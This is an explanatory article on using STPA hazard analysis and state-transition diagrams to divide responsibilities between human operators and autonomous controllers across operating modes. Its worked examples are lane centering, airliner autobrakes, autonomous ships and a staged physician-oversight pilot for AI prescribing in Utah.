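# Dividing control between a human operator and an autonomous controller across operating modes, using STPA and state-transition diagrams

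## Background: how STPA finds hazards in control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could kill someone or destroy something of value before an accident happens. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised it for systems that people and software control together, which now include many cars, ships, trains and underwater vehicles. These vehicles have an operator, a human who controls or supervises the system on board or remotely, and an autonomous controller, software that can issue commands without the operator ordering each one. They also switch between operating modes, so a task can pass from the operator to the software during operation.

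Lane centering is an everyday example. The software keeps a car in the middle of its lane, but whether it keeps helping when the driver steers slightly, say to edge away from a truck, depends on the make of car. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with lane centering for *Design intent gets lost in translation*. In the Tesla and General Motors systems of the time, lane centering switched off whenever the driver steered, and the General Motors system came back on only after the driver had re-centered the car. Most owners of both makes thought it stayed on. A driver who believed this could nudge the wheel, relax, and briefly leave the car with nobody steering it. The survey recorded what owners believed but not how they drove, so it doesn't show whether the false belief led to crashes.

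An engineer who lists the parts of that car and asks how each might fail will write down failures such as a blind camera, a dead steering motor, or a loose wire. The list will not include the case where the lane-centering system works and the driver is healthy, but the driver is mistaken about which of them is steering.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 are also relevant, though mode confusion was not the main problem. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Ford cars, steering themselves at more than 70 mph, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved before impact. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at those speeds the sensors might mistake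 a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and trigger unnecessary braking. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. The NTSB attributed the crashes mainly to distracted drivers who relied too much on the automation, one of whom was also impaired by alcohol. But a list of component failures would again miss the hazard of a driver relying on cruise control to do more than it was designed to do.

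### Accidents as a control problem

Older hazard analyses assume that component failures cause accidents, so reliable components prevent them. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, accepts this assumption for the relatively simple electromechanical machines of the past but rejects it for software-intensive systems. She replaces it with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model on which STPA is based. STAMP treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, and component failure as one of several ways of losing control.

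In her most recent statement of the case, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) makes two points that matter for shared control. The first is that software contributes to a loss when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behavior is unsafe in the system around it, rather than by wearing out or stopping at random. The second is that operators spend less of their time working the machinery and more of it supervising automation, and many of their errors arise because they are "confused about the current state of the system". The second point is an assertion by the method's inventor, but the lane-centering survey gives it some independent support.

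STPA analyzes control loops. In each loop, a controller issues control actions (commands) to a controlled process and gets feedback from it. The controller may be a person, a program or an organization's management. It has a process model, which consists of its beliefs about the process, its surroundings and the other controllers, and a control algorithm, which uses those beliefs to choose the next control action. When the controller is a human, engineers call the process model a mental model and refer to the control algorithm as procedures or decision-making. In software, a "belief" is the value of a variable.

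*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of the process. A driver who wrongly thinks that lane centering is on has a goal, a steering wheel and a clear view of the road, but control can still fail because the driver's model is wrong.

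The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows the same thing with no human in the loop. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use it as an example in the STPA handbook, as does Thomas in his tutorial. During the descent, the lander's legs swung out and vibrated, which made their sensors signal touchdown. The software registered a landing and shut off the descent engines about 40 meters above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had all performed as designed.

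### Step one: losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA using the wheel brakes of an airliner, a small example of control divided between people and software. A computer called the Brake System Control Unit can apply the brakes by itself after landing or when the crew rejects a take-off (the autobrake function), and it pulses the brakes when the wheels skid (the anti-skid function). The pilots arm and monitor the computer, and they can switch it off and brake by hand.

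The analyst starts with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death or injury, a damaged aircraft, or a failed mission. The analyst then works back to hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. For example, "the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard. The analyst can refine it into narrower hazards, such as too little deceleration after landing, or deceleration during take-off after the aircraft has passed the speed at which the crew must decide whether to stop.

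"Brake failure" is a cause, not a hazard, and an analyst who begins with causes tends to find only the ones already in mind. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the first list to about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft decelerate at a certain rate within a certain time of landing.

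### Step two: the control structure

Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the controlled processes, and the control actions and feedback that pass between them. Controllers with more authority are placed higher in the diagram. In the brake example, the flight crew is at the top, the control unit is below it, and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. Arrows pointing down are control actions (arm, disarm, brake), and arrows pointing up are feedback (wheel speed, fault indications). A separate arrow for manual braking runs directly from the crew to the brakes.

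The analyst also writes down each controller's responsibilities, meaning what it must do so that the constraints hold. These responsibilities determine what feedback the controller needs. If the control unit must brake automatically on landing, it needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, such as the one from the switches that sense weight on the wheels. If the crew must step in when the unit malfunctions, they need some indication of a malfunction. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component with nothing in the design to detect or resolve the conflict.

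### Step three: unsafe control actions

The analyst then works out when each control action would be dangerous. An unsafe control action is one that, given or withheld in a stated context, leads to a hazard in the worst case. The autobrake's brake command illustrates all four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the unit | Too little deceleration after landing |
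| Given | Brake command during a normal take-off | Deceleration past the decision speed |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Brake command comes too many seconds after touchdown | Too little deceleration after landing |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brake command ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Too little deceleration after landing |

These statements must include the context because a command alone can't be classed as safe or unsafe. Braking, for example, is essential on landing but dangerous during take-off. The context must also describe the actual conditions. "The unit brakes during a normal take-off" is a proper entry, but "The unit brakes because it wrongly registers a landing" is not, because it includes a cause, and STPA doesn't address causes until the fourth step.

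STPA analyzes human control actions in the same way. The crew's command to power off the control unit is unsafe if anti-skid is needed and the braking system is working normally, and withholding the command is unsafe if the system is behaving abnormally. Using the same method is useful for a system that passes control back and forth, because analysts ask the same four questions about the operator's decision to take over and the software's decision to act, and record the answers in the same kind of table.

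Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, the first row of the table must stay even though the pilots can always brake by hand. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the safeguard does not work, or the pilots react too late. As a result, the finished list does not show how likely any entry is. Leveson and Thomas also call the four types provably complete, but this applies only to the categories. An analyst can go through all four and still miss the context that matters.

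Each unsafe control action, turned around, becomes a constraint on one controller: the autobrake must not issue a brake command during a normal take-off.

### Step four: loss scenarios

The last step asks why. A loss scenario describes the causes that could lead to an unsafe control action, or that could stop a perfectly good control action from having its effect. On the controller's side Leveson and Thomas look for a physical failure, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, or a process model that does not match reality. They list four causes of false process models:

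- The controller receives incorrect feedback, which includes conflicting signals that it resolves the wrong way.
- It receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it, perhaps because it is busy with another task or switched off.
- It does not receive the feedback when it needs it. The signal comes late or never, and the controller may fall back on a default value.
- The necessary feedback does not exist in the design.

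The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. Mueller and colleagues screened the Tesla and General Motors owners for their survey by showing them a picture of an instrument display and asking where a driver would look to see whether the car was helping to steer. They excluded anyone who could not point to the right place. So the feedback was there, and the owners surveyed knew where to find it. That makes the second cause a better guess than the fourth, and suggests that adding another indicator light might not help much.

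The brake controller's model of the aircraft can be wrong in the same way. The crew has armed the autobrake and the aircraft begins its landing roll. While the anti-skid function operates, the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. The software treats zero wheel speed as a sign that the aircraft has stopped and issues no brake command, so the aircraft decelerates too little. No sensor has failed. The software has misinterpreted an accurate signal produced while another function of the same control unit was operating. An entry reading "wheel speed sensor failure" would miss this interaction, which is why Leveson and Thomas insist on whole scenarios and warn against lists of single factors.

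This fourth step used to depend heavily on the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, gives it more structure by sorting scenarios into four classes. Two concern unsafe commands, one where the controller had adequate feedback and one where it did not. The other two concern sound commands that did not have the proper effect. For the first class, he supplies a checklist of possible explanations for the controller's decision. Two of these bear directly on shared control, namely the controller's own internal mode and the updating of its process model. An update can go wrong in much the same ways as a control action: it may not happen, or it may be incorrect, too early, too late, or stopped too soon. For example, an operator who learns of a mode change five seconds after it happened has a late update. Thomas concedes that the new approach has more rules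 and takes longer to teach.

### What the drawing leaves out

Leveson and Thomas set three limits on how to read a control structure. The first is that it is a functional model, not a physical one. An arrow means that information can pass between two parties, whether by wire, radio or speech. The diagram does not usually show purely physical matters, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread.

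Engineers cannot run the control structure as a simulation, partly because it often includes humans, for whom no executable model exists. The analysis produces requirements, and they can build executable models from those afterwards.

An arrow from air traffic control to the flight crew means only that the design includes a way to send instructions. It does not guarantee that the controller will send the right instruction, that the radio will work, or that the pilots will comply (sometimes they should not). Similarly, an arrow marked "disengage" from a driver to a lane-centering system means only that the driver has a way to send that command. The third and fourth steps examine whether the system disengages on command and whether the driver notices that it has.

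A further difficulty, which matters more for systems that change modes, is that a single control structure neither lists the modes nor shows which events lead from one to the next. The brake diagram shows the automatic and manual paths side by side, as if both were always in use. In one scenario that Leveson and Thomas work through, the aircraft lands and the control unit correctly commands braking, but the brakes do not respond because an earlier command had put the braking system into an alternate mode that bypasses the unit. The diagram looks the same before and after that earlier command, even though the unit can no longer control the brakes. An analyst can write a mode into the context of an unsafe control action, as the table above does with "although the crew has armed the unit", but has to think of the mode first.

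## Responsibility, authority and level of autonomy

When an airliner's braking system switches to its alternate mode, the pilots must take over tasks from the control unit. STPA calls such tasks responsibilities, which Leveson and Thomas describe as "a refinement of the safety constraints". A safety constraint applies to the whole aircraft without specifying which part must enforce it, so the analyst divides it among the parts of the system.

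Three of the airliner's constraints concern deceleration. The stopping constraint requires the aircraft to slow down fast enough after landing or a rejected take-off. The steering constraint requires that uneven braking not swing it off the runway or taxiway. The take-off constraint forbids deceleration during take-off once the aircraft has passed the decision speed. Leveson and Thomas derive eight example responsibilities from these constraints.

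| Label | Holder | Responsibility | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Wheel brakes | Slow the wheels when the control unit or the crew commands it | Stopping |
| R-2 | Control unit | Apply the brakes when the crew asks | Stopping |
| R-3 | Control unit | Pulse the brakes in a skid | Steering |
| R-4 | Control unit | Brake automatically on landing or rejected take-off | Stopping |
| R-5 | Flight crew | Decide when the aircraft needs braking | Stopping, take-off |
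| R-6 | Flight crew | Choose automatic, normal or manual braking | Stopping |
| R-7 | Flight crew | Set up the control unit and autobrake | Stopping |
| R-8 | Flight crew | Monitor braking and, in a malfunction, disable the unit and brake by hand | Stopping, steering |

R-1 is an oddity, since the wheel brakes are a controlled process and decide nothing. The other seven each belong to one controller.

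In the right-hand column, only the crew has a responsibility that serves the take-off constraint, even though an autobrake that brakes during a normal take-off would violate it. The control unit gets a matching rule only in the third step, when the analyst turns that unsafe control action into a constraint on the unit. Leveson and Thomas offer the list as an example and don't call it complete, but they tell analysts to review responsibilities for conflicts and for gaps like this one.

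### From responsibility to feedback

The process model links each responsibility to the feedback needed to meet it. The analyst first identifies what information the controller needs, and then what feedback could provide it. For example, to pulse the brakes in a skid, the control unit must detect that the aircraft is skidding, which it can do using the wheel speeds and an instrument that senses the aircraft's motion.

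| Responsibility | What the controller must know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| R-2 (control unit) | The crew is asking for braking | Brake pedal applied |
| R-3 (control unit) | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, inertial reference unit |
| R-4 (control unit) | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has rejected the take-off | Weight on wheels, throttle lever angle |
| R-8 (flight crew) | The control unit is malfunctioning | Fault indication from the unit |

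The last row is the weakest because a fault indication covers only the faults that the unit can detect. If a momentary zero wheel speed causes the unit to treat the aircraft as stopped, it may detect no fault and give no indication. The crew would have to notice from the aircraft's motion that it wasn't slowing. Even a correct indication may not be enough. In another of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, the crew sees the fault indication but leaves the unit on because the operating procedures don't include an instruction to switch it off.

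### Responsibility, authority and blame

A responsibility is broader than a control action. To meet responsibility R-8, for example, the crew needs at least two commands, one to disable the unit and one to brake by hand. A responsibility also differs from a task, which is work that somebody performs. The control unit is responsible for handling skids throughout a landing on a dry runway, even if no skid occurs and it has no task to perform.

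Authority is the right to make a decision and have it prevail. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, who must generally follow their instructions, but pilots keep final authority over their own aircraft and can disobey when safety requires it. Problems arise when one party has the responsibility and another has the authority. Leveson cites an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its wheels hydroplaned, and the software did not register a landing. The pilots were responsible for stopping the aircraft, but the software kept them from activating the braking system until it was too late to avoid a bank at the end of the runway.

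It doesn't follow that the human should always have final authority. The designers had added that lockout to keep pilots from accidentally deploying reverse thrust in flight, the presumed cause of an earlier accident. Human-machine systems researchers Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the usual rule of giving the human final authority over the automation is right in some contexts and wrong in others, partly because human abilities are limited.

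Assigning responsibilities in STPA does not settle who is to blame for an accident. Software can have a responsibility in this sense, although it cannot be put on trial. Leveson expects her accident model to be of little use in lawsuits because it does not blame an accident on a person or group. Her main example is the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by US Air Force fighters over northern Iraq, which killed 26 people. The investigation identified 130 factors, but only one officer was court-martialed, and he was acquitted.

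### Two controllers, one process

How well a division of responsibilities works depends partly on how the controllers connect to each other. Leveson and Thomas compare several arrangements.

Two controllers can work in parallel on the same process, with neither in charge of the other. This is fast because, if several people can each abort a dangerous operation, nobody has to wait for a chain of command. The risk is diffusion of responsibility, where each controller assumes the other is dealing with the problem. Before the helicopter shootdown, the surveillance officer aboard a US radar aircraft thought she was responsible for tracking aircraft only south of a certain line, while the controller for the area to the north thought she was covering his area too.

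Controllers working in parallel can also contradict each other. In 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after an onboard collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave conflicting advice. One crew followed the system and the other the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

Placing one controller above the other makes the chain of command clearer. But the upper controller then acts through the lower one, so it reacts more slowly and depends on the lower one working. For example, a pilot who can brake only through a computer cannot brake if the computer stops passing on commands.

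The airliner avoids that problem with a bypass that lets the crew send manual commands directly to the brakes. Leveson and Thomas give no specific drawback for this arrangement, but their general list of causes for loss scenarios includes conflicting commands reaching the same component and a wrong rule for which command takes priority, and both fit this arrangement. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which command takes priority. For cars, analysts disagree on whether the driver belongs above the automation or beside it in the control structure.

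### An operator told to monitor

R-8 starts with the word "monitor", but monitoring is hard to do. For example, an operator on shore might have to monitor a ship's collision-avoidance software and take over if it goes wrong, using a display that shows only what the software reports. If a warning appears 20 seconds before the last point at which the ship could turn away, and the operator needs a minute to understand the situation, the operator cannot respond in time. It is then questionable whether the designer has really allocated this responsibility to the operator.

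A controller can arguably have a responsibility that it lacks the means to fulfil, because a responsibility states what the controller must do, whether or not it can. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check that the design includes the control actions and feedback that each responsibility needs. That check would be pointless if a responsibility existed only once those means were in place. Analysts need to write down even the responsibilities that a controller can't fulfil so that the check can reveal what is missing.

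Responsibilities are assigned to enforce constraints, but nothing in this design stops the ship from colliding, even though the operator is listed as responsible. An analyst should treat this as a gap, as if nobody had been assigned. The designer can close it by giving the operator an independent source of information and an earlier warning, or by making the software responsible for getting the ship out of danger by itself.

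Leveson and Thomas's check covers actions and feedback but not time, which they consider later in their method, when identifying control actions that come too late. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), state the timing condition directly. The automation's minimum deadline must be longer than the operator's maximum response time. The minimum deadline is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. The maximum response time is the longest the operator takes to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely. In the example, the deadline is 20 seconds and the response time is 60 seconds, so the design doesn't meet the condition.

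The response time is hard to determine. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator in a control center would very likely need less than a minute, but they base this partly on experiments in which car drivers needed about seven seconds, and ships are very different from cars. For a crew asleep in mid-ocean with no backup on shore, they suggest 20 minutes.

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code from the UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO), took effect in July 2026. It calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship at all times but may work from a control center on shore. Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* argues that the main danger is a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for operations but lacks the information, time, authority or means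 of intervention to fulfill that responsibility. To help prevent this, the Code calls for operators to have enough time and information to take charge, and for an override that is simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides. It does not settle who is legally liable.

Even with better displays and longer warnings, a human may not be able to monitor automation effectively. Leveson points out that people lose vigilance when they have nothing to do but watch a reliable machine, and they may have no way to tell that a computer is wrong if all their information comes from it. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, add that automation tends to hand over control in the situations that are hardest to understand, to an operator who is out of practice. They conclude that designers who rely on such an operator may be setting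 that person up to fail. They base their argument on human-factors expertise, not trials on ships, and make an exception for short tasks such as parking a car, where a driver can stay engaged.

### Why a level of autonomy does not settle who does what

Engineers often describe the division of work by a level of autonomy, a rank on a scale of how much a system does without a human. The scale for cars from SAE International, an engineering standards body, runs from 0, where the driver does the driving, to 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Ships have several scales. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used four degrees when it reviewed its rules, while the ship classification societies DNV and Lloyd's Register have five and seven levels respectively.

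Rødseth and Wennersberg object that autonomy does not come in degrees. They call automation autonomous only if it can control a given process under given conditions without a human watching. In their example, a ship's autopilot is autonomous on open water with nothing ahead for a good while, because the operator can safely leave it alone. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because someone has to keep judging whether it is still safe. If it is connected to a radar that warns the operator early enough, it is autonomous among obstacles too, until the warning sounds. The autopilot does the same thing in all three cases, so the operator could not tell from a level assigned to the autopilot whether to watch it.

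A single autonomy level is also a poor fit for a whole ship because its functions can need different levels. Fire protection may need to work without people for the entire voyage, while navigation does so only in some waters. Some scales also combine autonomy with where people are. IMO's second and third degrees both describe a remotely operated ship, and in gCaptain's summary they differ in whether seafarers are on board. Rødseth and Wennersberg treat the operator's location as relevant only because it changes the response time.

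They propose three main "cooperation modes" instead of levels. In the first, the operator is in control and must be able to intervene immediately. In the second, the automation can steer but needs the operator's continuous attention. In the third, the automation is in control and will call the operator in time. They treat "monitoring" separately, as something an operator may do whether or not the automation is in control, so a reader can't tell from that word alone who is in control.

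Rødseth and Wennersberg's definitions are clearer than a level of autonomy but coarser than a list of responsibilities. They hold that only one party is in control at a time. During an automatic landing, however, the brake unit applies the brakes while the crew monitors it and stays ready to disable it, so both have responsibilities for meeting the stopping constraint. Rødseth and Wennersberg also concede that their definitions could be seen as nothing fundamentally new. They support them with their own experience of assessing ships, not with a comparison of analyses done with and without the definitions.

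Regulators can still use autonomy scales to see which existing rules a new kind of ship affects, and classification societies use them to set requirements. Frizell and Weir agree that one level cannot describe a whole warship, but they keep the SAE scale because people know it and because it shows where control passes from the human to the machine, which they place between levels 2 and 3. They assign a level to each pairing of an operator with an automated system. In one of their examples, a designer reduces the crew by automating two jobs and having one person monitor both. Labeling each pairing shows the new monitoring role, which a single level for the ship would hide.

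The same paper also shows how a level can mislead. Frizell and Weir describe level 3 as automation in control with a driver who must monitor it. Under the SAE standard, a level 3 driver does not have to monitor the driving but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. These responsibilities need different feedback and amounts of time. A level is useful for spotting pairings that deserve a closer look, but somebody then has to write down who does what.

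*Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) similarly combines levels with modes and other descriptions, and calls for capability, authority, control and responsibility to be consistent with one another. The MASS Code is more detailed. According to Neves da Luz, it calls for a ship's planners to state which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, how they divide these functions between humans and software, and how people supervise them.

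That approach also helps with an objection to the draft Code. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, found that the draft's requirement for human oversight seemed to contradict its definition of an autonomous ship as one that performs some functions without human intervention. If steering and supervising the steering are separate responsibilities, software can steer while a person supervises. These assignments may change during a voyage, so the planners need to decide them for every operating mode and can record them in an allocation table. IMO's safety committee agreed on "Modes of Operation" as a working term for the Code in June 2023, according to IACS's *MASS Position paper* (2023).

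## Operating modes and the state-transition diagram

An allocation table has a column for each operating mode, so the analyst needs to know the modes first. A state-transition diagram lists them and shows which events move the system from one to another.

### A diagram with two modes

A state is a condition that a system stays in until something changes it. An event is something that happens at a particular moment, such as a button press or the loss of a signal. A transition is a change of state triggered by an event. Some transitions have a guard, a condition that must hold when the event happens for the system to change state. The initial state is the one the system starts in.

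The state-transition diagram for a simplified car with lane centering has two boxes, "driver steers" and "software steers". A short arrow with no source box points to "driver steers" and marks it as the initial state. An arrow labeled "driver presses the button" leads from there to "software steers", with the guard "the camera sees both lane lines". Two arrows lead back, labeled "driver turns the wheel" and "camera loses the lane lines".

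If the driver presses the button on a road with worn markings, the event occurs without triggering the transition. A driver who then relaxed would be wrong about which mode the system is in.

The formal version has four parts: a set of modes *M*, a set of events *E*, an initial mode *m*₀, and a transition rule δ, where δ(*m*, *e*) = *m*′ means that event *e* takes the system from mode *m* to mode *m*′. To include a guard, the analyst can split an event into two, one for when the condition holds and one for when it doesn't. The car then has two modes and four events, so the rule needs eight entries.

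| Event | Next mode if the driver is steering | Next mode if the software is steering |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button, lane lines visible | Software steers | ? |
| Driver presses the button, lane lines not visible | Driver steers | ? |
| Driver turns the wheel | Driver steers | Driver steers |
| Camera loses the lane lines | Driver steers | Driver steers |

The drawing has no arrow for a driver who presses the button while the software is already steering. By convention, a missing arrow means nothing changes, but many drivers would expect a second press to switch the system off. This gap is easier to see in the table than in the drawing, which is a good reason to write the rule out. Although the software gives up steering when the camera loses the lines, the case marked by the lower question mark could still occur if the driver pressed the button at almost the same instant.

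The rule also uses only the current mode and the event, not how the system got there. Suppose the designers want lane centering to pause when the driver steers and to resume once the driver has re-centered the car, as in the General Motors system that Mueller and colleagues asked owners about. Two modes are not enough for this, because if re-centering always started the software, a car whose driver had never pressed the button would begin to steer itself. The diagram needs a third mode, "paused", which the car enters when the driver steers and leaves when the driver has re-centered it.

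### What the simplified diagram leaves out

The diagram doesn't show the car's speed or its position in the lane, which change continuously. It doesn't show time either, so a transition looks instantaneous even though a driver may need several seconds to take over. It also omits most internal states of the software, such as starting up or calibrating a camera. Petri nets and computer-checked models can represent more of this detail, but they take more work.

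An operating mode is a state of the whole system in which the division of responsibilities stays fixed, so analysts give a state its own box in the diagram only if it changes that division. If calibrating the camera leaves every responsibility with the same holder, a separate box for it would only add a duplicate column to the allocation table. It would also add transitions to check. With *n* modes there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way transitions, or 30 for six modes and 380 for twenty, and somebody should check whether each one can happen.

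Merging states can go too far, though. "Driver steers" and "paused" should stay separate even though the driver steers in both, because in "paused" the software is also responsible for resuming only after the driver has re-centered the car. Combining them would also make the rule give two different results for the same event. Computer scientists simplifying such diagrams merge two states only if they look alike and every event leads from them to states that also match. That is a sensible test here too. A state that appears to duplicate another but reacts differently to an event usually has a responsibility that the analyst has not written down yet.

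Details left out of the diagram can still affect safety. When the airliner's brake controller mistakes a momentary zero wheel speed for a stopped aircraft, the operating mode doesn't change, so the diagram doesn't show the error. Analysts have to find this kind of error in STPA's fourth step.

### Phases, physical states and levels

People also use "mode" loosely for several other things, including a phase of the mission, such as take-off or the landing roll. The operating mode can change within a phase, as when an airline crew disables the autobrake partway through the landing roll and brakes by hand. It can also stay the same from one phase to the next, as when the crew keeps braking by hand while taxiing to the gate.

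A vehicle's physical state includes its speed and position. An aircraft rolling at 80 knots may be under automatic or manual braking, and slowing to 60 knots does not change which one is in use. Physical changes often trigger mode changes, as the loss of lane lines does in the car, but the analyst has to decide which ones do. When an underwater vehicle surfaces, its operating mode changes only if a responsibility also shifts between controllers, for example because an operator takes over once radio contact is possible.

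The mode can also change while the level of autonomy stays the same. With adaptive cruise control alone, software controls the car's speed and the driver steers. With lane keeping alone, the driver controls the speed and software steers. Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, point out that three well-known scales, from SAE, the US road safety regulator and Germany's highway research institute, give both arrangements the same level. But the driver does different work in each, and has a different task to take back if the software stops.

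### Driving states in cars

Lu and de Winter, of Delft University of Technology, describe driving as a set of states based on three tasks: controlling speed, steering and monitoring. Speed and steering each have a switch with two positions, driver or automation, which gives four combinations. If the driver controls either one, the driver must monitor all the time. If the automation controls both, the required monitoring can vary, so this combination splits into three states.

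| State | Speed | Steering | Monitoring required of the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Constant |
| 2.1 | Automation | Driver | Constant |
| 2.2 | Driver | Automation | Constant |
| 3 | Automation | Automation | Constant |
| 4 | Automation | Automation | Some of the time |
| 5 | Automation | Automation | None |

These states are effectively operating modes. A command to the automation does not always change the state. For example, a driver who adjusts the set speed while cruise control stays on remains in the same state.

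Lu and de Winter separate changes of control from changes of monitoring, such as a move from State 3 to State 4. This works for studying how drivers steer and brake. In a hazard analysis, though, a move from State 3 to State 4 can be a handover even if nobody touches the wheel. If the driver may now look away, the driver no longer has to catch every problem, and the software has to detect when it needs help and call the driver back in time.

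In the 2015 paper, the monitoring column records how much the driver *must* monitor. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, keep the six states but define them by what the driver is actually doing, so two people using the same system on the same road can be in different states if one is watching and the other is not. This helps researchers compare experiments, which is the purpose of the later paper.

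The 2016 definition is a poor way to define an operating mode, because a diagram built on it would record a hazard as a legitimate mode. The distracted Ford drivers in the NTSB's report were supposed to watch the road. Under the 2015 definition, they were in State 3 and failing to do their part. Under the 2016 definition, they had moved to State 4 or 5, where a driver who looks away fits the description of the state. A responsibility is what a controller must do, so an operating mode has to be defined by the monitoring required of the driver. The analyst can then ask what happens when a driver doesn't provide it.

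The driver and the software can also work on the same task at once, for example when a motor applies a guiding force to the steering wheel. Lu and colleagues call this a dynamic state, in which both switches are on and each party's input has a weight. An analyst can treat it as one operating mode as long as the responsibilities stay the same while the weights vary. If the software's share can grow until the driver is effectively no longer steering, the analyst has to choose a threshold for that share and define crossing it as an event.

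### Four types of control change

Lu and de Winter sort changes of control by asking who starts the change and who is in control afterwards.

| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | The driver notices that the automation has missed an obstacle and takes over |
| Driver | Automation | The driver switches on adaptive cruise control |
| Automation | Driver | The automation reaches its limits and warns the driver to take over |
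| Automation | Automation | The automation takes over from a driver who is having a heart attack |

The party that starts a change is usually ready for it. The first and last rows are therefore less worrying in one respect, because whoever ends up in control chose the moment. In the middle two rows, control goes to the other party, which may not be prepared. Lu and de Winter consider the third row especially dangerous. A driver who switches on cruise control has been driving and probably knows the road conditions, whereas a driver who gets a sudden warning may know very little about them.

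The later paper also distinguishes optional changes from mandatory ones, which gives six types. Both kinds of driver-initiated change can be optional or mandatory. For example, a driver may switch cruise control off out of preference or because it has failed. Changes that the automation starts are always mandatory, on the grounds that software follows its rules and has no preferences. If the car suggests a change and the driver accepts, Lu and colleagues count it as started by the driver.

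The classification is weak where the driver and the automation swap responsibilities. Lu and colleagues argue that control always passes from one party to the other, but in a move from their State 2.1 to their State 2.2, the driver takes over the speed and gives up the steering. The question "who is in control afterwards?" then has no single answer. An analyst can avoid this by asking the question separately for each responsibility.

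The scheme covers only changes that succeed, so it leaves out failed attempts such as the button press on a road with worn markings. It also omits the steps between a takeover request and the moment the driver has control, and it doesn't count a car that nobody is controlling as a driving state. Hazard analysts can use the four types to sort the arrows on a diagram, but they have to look for the omitted cases themselves.

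### Are stages of oversight operating modes?

The definition should also work for systems that don't move. In October 2026, Utah let software from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with physician oversight in three stages (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The software is the autonomous controller, and the physicians who supervise it are the operators.

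According to the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same frequencies. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. A physician is supposed to catch mistakes under either schedule, but the difference affects how soon that might happen.

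| Responsibility | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer patients outside the agreed limits, such as those with severe acne | Software | Software | Software |
| Decide whether a prescription goes out | Two physicians | Software | Software |
| Review each prescription afterwards | Not assigned | Physician | Physician for the sample and for reported problems; otherwise nobody |

The first two stages are different operating modes. The change between them is a handover because the decision to issue a prescription passes from the physicians to the software.

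It is less clear whether the third stage is a separate mode, because that depends on how the responsibility is worded. If it is "review the software's prescriptions", a physician holds it in both later stages and just reviews fewer prescriptions in the third, so the mode hasn't changed. If it is "review each prescription", nobody holds it for most patients in the third stage. The second wording is better because a safety constraint would protect each patient. If physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, a harmful one that nobody reports has only a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed. With that wording, the third stage is a separate mode, but entering it is not a handover, because the physicians give up a responsibility that the software does not take on.

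The pilot's stages are operating modes rather than just phases of a trial, because moving forward depends on more than patient numbers. According to the company's blog post, which ABC News summarized, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, and each advance requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. In a state-transition diagram, the approval is the event and the other conditions are guards. The diagram also needs a transition back, because the Utah Office of AI Policy requires the company to pause autonomous prescribing and return to full physician review after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach.

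Lu and de Winter's four types don't quite fit these changes, because a regulator, rather than the operator or the software, approves each advance. A larger control structure would include the regulator as a controller above both.

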